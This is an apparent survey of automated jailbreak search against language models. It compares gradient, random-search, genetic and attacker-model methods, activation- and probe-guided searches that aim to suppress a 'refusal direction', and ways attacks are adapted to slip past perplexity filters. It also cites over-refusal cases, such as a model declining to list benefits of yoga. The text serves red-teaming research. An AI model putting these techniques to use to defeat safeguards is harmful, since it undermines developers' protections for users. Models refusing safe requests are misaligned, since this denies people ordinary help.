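# Searching for adversarial prompts with a model's internal representations, compared with black-box search

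## How adversarial prompts are searched for, and what access each method needs

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input built to make a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Users of the first public chatbots wrote such prompts by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also found them with programs that try many candidates, keep the promising ones and alter them further. Developers use these programs to find weaknesses before release, a practice called red teaming, but attackers can use them too. Most of the programs rate a candidate by what the target model writes, or by the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Some newer ones instead use the numbers the model computes while producing its reply, in which researchers have found signs of a coming refusal. It is an open question whether using these internal numbers makes the search more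 efficient, or its prompts more readable or more likely to work on other models.

### Proposal, score and access

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) defines the problem as finding, for a harmful request R, a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = yes, where the judge is the model or person deciding whether the reply counts as compliance. On a well-trained model, almost every early candidate gets a "no", so the searcher can't tell which candidates are closer to succeeding. Most methods therefore add a graded score that can improve before the first success.

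A search needs a way to propose candidate prompts and a way to score them, and its designer can choose the two separately. Proposals may come from gradients, random edits, a genetic algorithm that recombines earlier candidates, or a second language model. The score may come from the reply, from the probabilities of tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads and writes), or from activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. These two choices determine what access the search needs. With black-box access, the searcher can only send prompts and read the replies. Score access adds the token probabilities, and white-box access adds weights, activations and gradients.

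| Method | Proposal | Score | Least access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Token swaps ranked by gradient | Probability of an affirmative opening | White-box |
| Random search (PRS, SAA) | Random edits to a suffix | Probability of one affirmative token | Score |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | Probability of an affirmative opening | Score |
| PAIR, TAP | Attacker model | Judge's rating of the reply | Black-box |
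| Repeated sampling | Random changes to the spelling | Judge's verdict only | Black-box |

The usual division of attacks into white-box and black-box doesn't separate how a search proposes prompts from how it scores them. GCG needs the weights because it computes gradients through every layer, but it scores prompts only by the probability of a few output words. If a gradient search that scores candidates by activations outperforms PAIR, the gain could come from the activations or from the gradients. A fair test of internal signals changes only the score and keeps the proposal method, starting prompt and budget the same. Two published experiments come close to this. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) keeps a GCG-style optimiser and changes its objective, and *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte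 and colleagues, 2026) does the same with AutoDAN's genetic loop.

### The output-only baselines

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). GCG adds a suffix to the unchanged request and alters that suffix to raise the probability that the reply opens with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. The restatement matters because a suffix that changed the subject could also produce a "Sure". Because tokens can't be changed by small amounts, GCG uses the gradient to roughly estimate how much each possible token swap at each position would help. It then samples from the most promising swaps, measures each exactly by running the model, and keeps the best. To find a universal suffix, which works on many different requests, GCG sums the objective over several requests and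 several models. On the open model Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target opening for 88 of 100 test strings, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that differs mainly in choosing a single position to change before comparing swaps at each step.

**Random search** does not use gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues put the request into a handwritten template, add a suffix, change a few neighbouring tokens at random, and keep the change if it raises the probability of one affirmative token at the start of the reply. A suffix that works on an easy request then serves as the starting point for a harder one. Later papers call the method PRS (prompt and random search) or SAA (simple adaptive attacks). Andriushchenko and colleagues reported full success on 50 requests against several models from 2023 and 2024, but they matched the method to the access each model allowed. They used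 other methods on the Claude models, because random search needs probabilities and the interface did not give them. A good part of the success also came from the template, which worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search. A comparison that gives the template to only one method therefore measures the template's effect as well as the search method's.

**AutoDAN** (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps its prompts readable by working with ordinary prose. It starts with a handwritten jailbreak and has a language model write variants of it. Each variant is scored by the log-probability the target model assigns to an affirmative opening, as in GCG. In each generation, the search keeps the best variants unchanged, swaps sentences between others, and has the language model reword some of the results. A second level of the search scores individual words using the scores of the prompts that contain them,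 then replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms.

AutoDAN's fitness score has caused some confusion about what access the method needs. Collu and colleagues describe the method as black-box, but a few lines later they give a score that can't be computed with black-box access. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, seem to class it as a white-box attack. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, correctly write that only GCG requires white-box access among the five attacks they compare. AutoDAN needs score access that gives the probability of a whole chosen phrase, including tokens the model would not have produced by itself. An interface that lists the most likely first tokens can be enough for random search but not for AutoDAN, so in practice AutoDAN runs on models with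 open weights.

**PAIR** and **TAP** use an attacker model to rewrite prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacker reads all of this before trying again. Several such conversations run in parallel. TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, replaces the single line of attempts with a tree. At each step it generates several variants, uses an evaluator model to discard the unpromising ones before the target sees them, and keeps only the highest-scoring branches after the target replies. Against GPT-4 Turbo, removing the branching lowered the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing the pruning kept the success rate within 12 points of the full method's but nearly doubled the number of queries. In the first pruning step,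 the evaluator predicts from a prompt's text whether it is promising, which a signal from the target's internal representations might also predict.

**Repeated sampling** involves almost no search, because earlier attempts don't inform later ones. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the capitalization and letters of a request and resent it until a judge flagged a reply. They succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and on 41% with up to 100. Success was often due to chance, as a successful prompt produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when sent again. Repeated sampling is therefore a baseline for other methods, since a search guided by a score has to do better than the same number of random attempts.

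### Activations, the refusal direction and probes

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total after a layer is the activation at that layer. Later tokens draw on earlier ones, so the vector at the last token of a prompt contains information from the whole prompt. The model computes the first token of its reply from this vector, so if it is about to refuse, the vector should already contain some trace of that.

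In June 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how simple the trace can be. They ran 13 open chat models, of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded activations at the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. At each layer and position they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

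r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This gave a set of candidate vectors for each model. They kept the one that did most to control refusal on further prompts while disturbing other behaviour least. Two interventions tested it. To erase the direction they replaced every activation x, at every layer, by

x′ = x − (x·r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The subtraction removes whatever part of x lies along r̂ and leaves the rest. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer. In the opposite test they added r at a single layer, and models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

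Both interventions alter the model while it runs, so neither is a prompt. A smaller experiment in the same paper provides the link to prompt search. Arditi and colleagues took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and 128 harmful instructions that the model refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instruction was alone or followed by the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they looked like those of harmless instructions. Several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, had shifted from the instruction to the suffix. The adversarial suffix had therefore suppressed the refusal direction, which raises the question of whether a search could aim for that suppression from the start. As the paper concedes, one suffix on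 one small model is thin support for the idea. The paper also leaves open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted eleven directions and showed that pushing a model along different ones produces different styles of refusal. The literature review in *Minionese* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that researchers read the first at the instruction and the second just after it. A model may therefore still represent a prompt as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still computes the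 refusal direction as a difference of two means, now from 450 prompts of each kind. In a search, a candidate prompt may score well on one direction while the model refuses it through another.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations while the model stays fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation, w a learned vector of weights, b a learned threshold and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A linear probe is therefore a direction plus a threshold. Winninger and colleagues found that the weights of their trained probes nearly lined up with the refusal direction and that the threshold was close to zero. The two differ mainly in how they are obtained. The refusal direction is calculated from averages, which is quick, whereas a probe is trained to place the boundary where it best separates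 individual prompts.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, roughly

x ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where c is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and nearly all of the a's are zero for any given token. Researchers then inspect which texts switch a feature on and give it a name. A search could try to lower the features that accompany refusal and leave the others alone, which is a finer aim than a single direction permits. It also inherits two sources of error, since the sum only approximates the activation and the names are people's guesses.

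All these tools show what information an observer can read from an activation, but the model may not use that information. Collu and colleagues acknowledge this about their own probes. The probe in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) told correct refusals from mistaken ones with near-perfect accuracy at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. The paper points out that the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have learned only those differences. Erasing or adding a direction gives stronger evidence, because the experimenter changes the activation and the model's behaviour changes with it. The layer at which the activation changes still matters, though. When Winninger and colleagues optimised prompts against a probe at one early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, that probe classified the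 prompts as harmless, but the activations drifted back in later layers and the model refused every time. A search that optimises a signal the model doesn't use will appear to make steady progress but produce prompts that fail.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Models also refuse requests they should answer, and these refusals provide a harmless illustration. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them. One pair contrasts "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, with "kill a person". *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that took the Python question to be unsafe and refused it.

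Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, with all values invented for this example. Two harmful prompts have activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two harmless prompts have activations (0, −1) and (2, −3), with mean (1, −2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the refusal direction is the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation (u, v) onto this direction is 0.6u + 0.8v, which is 4.0 for the harmful mean and −1.0 for the harmless mean. The halfway point between them is 1.5.

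| Wording | Activation | Projection (lower is better) | Probability of "Sure" (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Could you help me kill a Python process? | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| Could you help me stop a Python process? | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Which command stops a Python process? | (1, −1.5) | −0.6 | 0.05 |

The original wording lies on the harmful side of the halfway point, and the model refuses it. Among the three rewordings, a search guided by projection ranks "Which command stops a Python process?" first, while a search guided by the probability of "Sure" ranks it last. This is because "Sure" is a natural reply to a question beginning "Could you", but a model can comply with a "Which command" question just by naming the command. The probability of "Sure" is also misleadingly high for "Could you help me kill a Python process?",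 whose projection of 2.6 is still on the harmful side of the halfway point.

The projection ignores any movement at right angles to r̂. An activation at (−3, 3) projects to 0.6, as does one at (1, 0), although the two are five units apart and the first is close to neither group of prompts. A long search may well reach such points. Maskey and colleagues compared the average shift behind mistaken refusals in Llama 3.1 8B with the ordinary refusal direction and found a cosine of 0.41 at layer 17, so moving one unit along that shift changes the projection onto the refusal direction by only 0.41 units. In a real model, the projection would therefore miss much of what separates a refused Python question from an answered one.

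### How experiments measure success, fluency, cost and transfer

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as compliance. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as the average of a classifier's yes-or-no verdicts over all test prompts, with the target model always choosing its most likely next token. They found that the length of the reply alone could shift the rate by up to 30% under the older practice of searching replies for stock phrases. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 88% of the time but counted 16% of the failures as successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted only 7% of the failures as successes but missed 47% of the real successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they thought it better to undercount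 successes than to count false ones.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to wrongly count one as a success. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, 100 failed attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one false success. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand for this reason. Mazeika and colleagues warn against grading an attack with the same measure it optimised. By that rule, a probe used to guide a search must not also be used to judge whether the search succeeded.

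A success rate also means little without the number of tries. If M stored attempts on a request contain k successes, the chance that a random N of them include at least one success is 1 − C(M−k, N)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b things from a. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) averages this over all requests and reports it with the expected number of queries to the first success, (M+1)/(k+1). With 4 successes among 100 attempts, ten tries include at least one success about 35% of the time, and the first success comes after about 20 queries on average. The paper stresses that the formula describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ from each other. Extrapolating beyond the stored attempts is riskier. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their success rates and used it to predict the effect of ten times as many samples, with an average error of 4.6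 percentage points, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law.

The standard measure of fluency is perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. If the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Because perplexity depends on the model used, Boreiko and colleagues replaced the model with a table of how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a large collection of ordinary text, and set a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. Both measures only approximate fluency. They catch gibberish, but a sentence made of common word pairs can still be nonsense.

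The resources a search uses can be measured in queries, running time or arithmetic operations. Queries to the target matter most to someone who pays for each one or wants to avoid being noticed. Chao and colleagues needed an average of 10 queries per success on Vicuna and gave GCG a budget of about 256,000, but the smaller figure leaves out the computation done by the attacker model and the judge. Running time depends on the hardware. Boreiko and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a search performs, which can be compared across machines. For a search guided by activations, the total should include the work of collecting the prompts and training the probe, which is spread over all the requests that use the probe. Scoring candidates at a middle layer saves computation, because the remaining layers don't have to be run for those that are rejected.

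A prompt transfers if it also succeeds on a model other than the surrogate, the model used to find it. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tested them on GPT-4, where 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's succeeded. On GPT-3.5 the order reversed, with 52% for PAIR and 57% for GCG, so results on one target model are weak evidence about transfer in general. These percentages count only prompts that had already succeeded on the surrogate. By this measure, a search that solves 5 of 100 requests and finds 4 prompts that transfer scores 80%, while one that solves 80 and finds 40 that transfer scores only 50%.

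## Output-only attacks compared at equal compute and equal fluency

Winninger and colleagues built their activation-guided search on GCG, and Collu and colleagues built theirs on AutoDAN. An improvement on either method means more if the method was already strong. The success rates in the original papers aren't enough to judge how strong GCG and AutoDAN were, because each team chose its own models, judge, number of attempts and tolerance for gibberish. Since 2025 several groups have rerun the output-only attacks under common rules, and in most of these comparisons GCG and AutoDAN did worse than simpler methods.

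### Five attacks under one limit on odd wording

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, first as published and then under a shared limit on how unusual the wording of a prompt may be. To set the limit they took 1 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, papers and forum posts from Dolma, a public text collection, and counted how often each token follows each other token. The counts give the probability of token b after token a:

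P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

Here C(a, b) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(a) the number of times a occurs. They add 1 to every pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven such pairs, and its perplexity is

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

A prompt passes the filter if every eight-token window in it scores below 38,276. A window fails only when its token pairs are, on a geometric average, rarer than 1 in 38,276. This limit is generous, and the filter rejected only one of 300 harmful requests in plain English. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because many sequences of three or more tokens are rare even in normal writing.

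Those 300 requests, from HarmBench, also served as the test set for the attacks. Every model ran with the safety instructions that Meta wrote for Llama 2, and HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. Two of the authors labelled 2,000 replies by hand to check it. The classifier agreed with them 92% of the time, and its mistakes were mostly on the cautious side, as it missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 4% of the failures. The fifth attack in the comparison, BEAST, lengthens a suffix token by token and keeps the most promising versions. These are the average success rates over the ten models:

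| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Before the attacks were adapted, the perplexity filter stopped PRS entirely and GCG almost entirely. (The paper reports a 9% average for GCG in this condition, but the ten per-model rates average about 1%.) Boreiko and colleagues then adapted every attack in the same basic way, by making the search drop candidates that the filter would reject, which restored most of the lost success. PRS ended seven percentage points below its unfiltered rate and still succeeded more than three times as often as GCG. The filter barely affected PAIR and BEAST, which produce fairly natural text, but these attacks rarely succeeded even without it. Testing GCG or PRS against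 the filter without adapting the attack would have led to the opposite conclusion about which methods to worry about.

The averages combine very different success rates on individual models. AutoDAN's success rate was between 61% and 69% on Gemma 2 2B, Starling 7B and Vicuna 13B, but no more than 5% on any of the six Llama models. On those Llama models, GCG's ranged from 1% to 36% and PRS's from 82% to 97%. Newer Llama models were no safer against adapted PRS, which succeeded on 63% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 96% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

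PRS had a handwritten template and a suffix prepared in advance, and Boreiko and colleagues did not report GCG with the same help. They also had the judge look at up to ten points along each PRS run. An unknown part of the 61-point gap between PRS and GCG therefore comes from the template and the extra verdicts, so the gap does not prove that gradients are of little use in choosing tokens. The result still weakens the case for methods that need white-box access, because random edits, a good template and the probability of one token were enough to succeed nearly every time against most of these models. PRS also used the least compute for the success it achieved.

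Gemma 7B resisted the attack better, at 46%, because it often produced the affirmative token and then immediately refused. PRS quickly found prompts that made this token very likely, which brought its score close to the maximum without preventing the refusal. If the activations already encoded the coming refusal, a search that scored them would still have had something to improve. That is a guess, since Boreiko and colleagues did not examine activations. They saw the pattern only with the safety instructions in place.

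"Equal fluency" here means only that all the prompts passed the same limit on word-pair perplexity. On Llama 2 7B, adaptation lowered the word-pair perplexity of PRS suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just inside the limit, and Llama 2's own perplexity on them fell from about 784,000 to 56,000. The adapted suffixes are mostly common English words, but they don't form sentences. When Boreiko and colleagues set a stricter limit, which 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. That limit would also reject about one ordinary passage in twenty, and more in some languages. Even the looser limit rejected 29% of the test requests when translated into German and 69% in Finnish, though none in Chinese or Korean.

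### Operations, calls and hours

Boreiko and colleagues measured the compute behind each attack with a standard estimate, in which a model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, and computing gradients adds about four more. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads 100 tokens thus performs about 1.4 trillion operations. The total includes every model used in the search, so PAIR's total includes its attacker and its judge. They point out that the estimate omits the work that went into existing templates, so it understates the effort behind PRS and AutoDAN, which reuse them. They argue that this matters less in practice because developers are likely to patch well-known templates.

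Counting operations also exposes a weakness in some defences. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter, using a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. The word-pair filter cut the success rate to 62% and raised the median to 5.2 × 10¹⁶. A filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity also cut the success rate to 62%, but raised the median to 2.3 × 10¹⁷, because the attacker had to run the model again to check each candidate. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra compute gives a false sense of security. In an evaluation with a smaller compute budget, the model would have appeared robust when the attack only needed to run longer.

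*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view of such increases in compute. It borrows the work factor from cryptography, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it, and argues that making attacks take enough effort may protect a system as well as making them fail. Which view is right depends on how large the increase is. On a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second, an attack takes about 9 minutes per request with one filter and 39 with the other. A determined attacker would wait the extra half hour, but someone who needed thousands of prompts might not.

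To measure the work factor, Ehghaghi and colleagues tracked the average compute spent per request up to the point where an attack had succeeded on half of the requests. They compared GCG, PAIR and a set of eight ready-made templates tried in random order, with ten random seeds and at most ten steps per request. Their cost formulas show why a step means something different for each attack. A template step costs one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR adds a rewrite by the attacker model. A GCG step costs

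(128 + 3) × 2NL + reply + verdict

where N is the number of parameters, L the length of the prompt in tokens, 128 the number of candidates that the search evaluates, and 3 an allowance for the gradient. For a 7B model and a 100-token prompt, the first term comes to about 183 trillion operations. Writing a 250-token reply takes 3.5 trillion.

On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed 400 trillion operations per request to reach the halfway mark, PAIR 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 73% of requests, PAIR on 97% and the templates on 94%. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested the 0.5B version and found that moving to the larger model raised GCG's compute 20-fold but the templates' only 2.8-fold. They conclude that size protects far more against gradient attacks than against attacks that need little compute. GCG's success rate did fall, from 99% on the smaller model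 to 73% on the larger, but much of the 20-fold rise occurs because the compute for each GCG candidate is proportional to the target's size, and the larger target has about 15 times the parameters. The judge, which accounts for a good part of a template attack's compute, stays the same size.

The GCG figure also calls for caution because GCG can have done little optimisation. Each step takes roughly 200 trillion operations, so 400 trillion allows an average of two steps per request. Boreiko and colleagues allowed GCG 500 steps, compared with ten in this study. The experiment is best read as a comparison of what attacks achieve almost at once, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't show how well they can do if run for longer.

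Safety training can also make one attack less successful and another more so. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B against a version with additional safety training on adversarial prompts in natural language. The training lowered PAIR's success rate after ten steps from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the readable prompts used in training and the odd token sequences that GCG produces. A search method's success on a model can therefore depend on which kinds of attack the developers trained the model to resist.

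Arithmetic operations are hard to count when the target is a commercial model of unknown size. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every attack the same number of target calls, meaning replies from the target, and records calls to the attacker model separately. Every black-box attack has to make target calls, and anyone can count them. An attacker on a commercial service is also likely to run short of them, since repeated harmful requests can lead to rate limits or a suspended account.

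The ranking depends on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led repeated sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but after 100 calls repeated sampling led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Over five models, with up to 100 calls each, repeated sampling averaged 81.3%, TAP 70.3%, PAIR 60.8% and AutoDAN 27.7%. AutoDAN's score is weak evidence about the original method, which needs token probabilities, because the test allowed only black-box access. Three methods did better than repeated sampling with far fewer calls. CipherChat, which writes the request in a code or cipher, reached 88.5% with at most five calls. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates that present requests as programming tasks, reached 90.7% with at most eight calls. ReNeLLM, in which an attacker model rewords the request and embeds it in another task, reached 98.7% with an average of 3.9 calls. ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly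 because it makes more attacker calls, as a separate model can send a draft back for rewriting several times before the target sees it. He et al. found no attacker-model method that used few calls to both the attacker and the target.

All five of those models date from 2024 or 2025. On 100 requests to newer ones, with 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as a stricter judge, four of the attacks had these success rates:

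| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 7% | 2% | 12% |

CodeAttack's decline fits the prediction that fixed templates don't stay effective. The change of judge can't explain most of the decline, because under the same judge CodeAttack still succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests to OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. None of the four attacks leads on all three models, but a new attack that He and colleagues designed after the comparison does, with success rates of 85%, 80% and 46%. The figures in the table are therefore not an upper limit for black-box methods.

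The gpt-oss results hint that activations might be useful when a model's refusals are all worded alike. PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but only on 41.0% and 30.5% of requests to the two gpt-oss models. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy based on the target's last reply, fell from 92.0% to 38.5% and 16.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models word their refusals so uniformly that the refusals give AutoDAN-Turbo little information. Repeated sampling, which ignores the content of refusals, lost much less. Two prompts that draw the same refusal may still produce different activations, and a search could use that difference to identify which prompt came closer to succeeding, though none of these studies tested this.

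Running time, the third common measure, is the easiest to understand but the hardest to compare. BEAST originally stopped after one minute on a graphics processor, but Boreiko and colleagues ran it for longer so that they could compare it with the other attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that, for 200 requests with up to ten steps each, GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one processor, while PAIR or the templates took half an hour to an hour. This roughly matches the tenfold difference in operations, but running time is not always proportional to operations. When a model writes one reply at a time, much of the processor sits idle while it waits for memory, so an attack made of many short replies saves time only if the attacker generates them in batches.

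The choice of measure matters particularly for a search guided by activations, which has to run on a model with open weights. If the attacker then sends the finished prompt to a commercial model, the attack uses a single target call, even if the search took weeks of computing. Counting target calls leaves out the computing used in the search, which counting operations would include. For an attack on the open model itself, operations or hours are the natural measure, because there is no provider to suspend the attacker's account.

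### More replies or better prompts

Most optimising attacks spend their whole budget on improving a prompt and then ask for one reply. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked whether some of that compute would do more good if the attacker sent the same prompt many times and kept the worst reply. They treat the attack as a problem of dividing a budget B:

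total cost of optimisation steps + total cost of sampled replies ≤ B

The researchers saved every intermediate prompt from runs of five attacks on four open models and sampled many replies to each. They then calculated how well each attack would have done with the compute budget split differently between searching for prompts and sampling replies. Sampling a reply takes far less compute than a search step. One step of GCG uses as much compute as 92 replies, one step of AutoDAN as much as 322, and one step of PAIR, the least demanding attack, as much as 35. In a standard GCG run, the single reply at the end accounts for less than 0.01% of the compute.

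In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps of GCG followed by one reply succeeded on 37% of requests, while 5 steps followed by 50 replies succeeded on 46%. Each step takes as much compute as 92 replies, so the long run used the equivalent of 23,001 replies and the short one 510, about 45 times less. The five steps may have contributed nothing, since 50 replies to the bare request, with no suffix, also gave 46%. But sampling alone had limits. A thousand replies to the bare request reached 65%, while 250 steps followed by 50 replies reached 79%. Across all their experiments, sampling cut the compute needed for a given success rate by a factor of up to 100 and raised success at equal compute by up to 37 percentage points.

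Sampling can't replace optimisation on every model. Beyer and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply. Against this model, 5 optimisation steps with 50 sampled replies succeeded on 4% of requests, as did 250 steps with one reply. Using 250 steps with 50 replies raised the success rate to 52%. When a model almost never complies, optimisation has to make compliance more likely before sampling can find it. The highest success rates from sampling are probably somewhat inflated, because each additional reply is another chance for the judge to count a failure as a success.

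Beyer and colleagues also compared the prompts from each step with the first prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, produced prompts that consistently worked better as the search went on. AutoDAN's prompts barely improved, although on two of the models its handwritten starting templates were already so effective that there was little room for improvement. Even when an attack's prompts barely improve, its measured success can rise steadily over the run simply because each step gives it another try. The same could happen with a search guided by a probe. To show that the probe helps, an experiment has to compare late prompts with early ones at an equal number of replies, or compare the search with one that picks candidates at random.

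GCG's improvements came from fewer refusals. Among the replies that complied, the share that the judge rated as highly harmful hardly changed over the run. A success rate may not show this, since a reply can comply and still be irrelevant or incomplete. The result also suggests a limit on what a refusal direction or refusal probe can add, because output-based optimisation already lowers the chance of refusal.

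Some of GCG's remaining weakness lies in its objective. The fixed opening "Sure, here is" is unnatural for many newer models, so Beyer and colleagues tried rewarding prompts that make the first token as unpredictable as possible, so that a model that would nearly always refuse begins its replies in more varied ways. With one reply, this did no better than the usual objective. With 50 replies on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised success from 46% to 64% after 5 steps, but only from 79% to 84% after 250. An activation-based objective that beats "Sure, here is" has therefore not yet beaten the best output-based one. Output-based optimisers are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have designed some that outperform more than 30 published ones at a fixed compute budget.

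*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns. The first step of TAP produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, and by the third step the yield had dropped sharply. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, which rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal and does not iterate. Some of the decline across TAP's steps would appear even if every step were equally effective, because the easy requests succeed first, leaving harder ones for later steps. The analysis by Beyer and colleagues, which compares prompts at the same number of replies, is better evidence that many searches gain little from their earlier attempts.

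### Why attacker-model methods rank so differently

PAIR came fourth of five in the experiment by Boreiko and colleagues. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) found that attacks which rewrite prompts tend to use compute most efficiently. It compared four kinds of attack (token optimisation, rewriting by a language model, selection among samples, and genetic search) on a shared scale of operations, across several model families and sizes. Prompt-based updates made better progress than optimisation-based ones when both started from the same state. Prompt-based attacks also combined high success with high stealth.

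The two studies disagree partly because they tested different attacks. PRS clearly performed best in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison, but Ehghaghi and colleagues, whose results favour PAIR over GCG, did not test it. The conflict remains even without PRS, because Boreiko and colleagues also found that GCG beat PAIR, by 28% to 13%.

PAIR's success rate varies even more than its rank. On Llama 3.1 8B, Boreiko and colleagues measured 4% and He and colleagues 79.5%. The number of prompts can explain only a little of this gap, since the first team allowed up to 60 per request and the second up to 100. However, the 60 were split into 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, so the attacker had little chance to learn from replies. The teams also counted successes differently. Boreiko and colleagues used PAIR's internal judge, the open model Mixtral, to determine when to stop, then scored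 the final result with the HarmBench classifier. He and colleagues checked every reply with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and counted the request as solved as soon as one reply qualified as a success. A working prompt that the attack failed to recognise would therefore count only under the second procedure.

The two judges may also treat rewritten requests differently. An attacker model can gradually make a request milder as it rewrites it. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the reply carries out the original request, while a general safety classifier may be more likely to count a reply as a success if it is harmful in some other way. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model Llama 2's safety instructions, which make simple attacks less likely to succeed. The attacker model is a less likely explanation, because their Mixtral 8x7B was larger than the Qwen2.5 7B that He and colleagues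 used. None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

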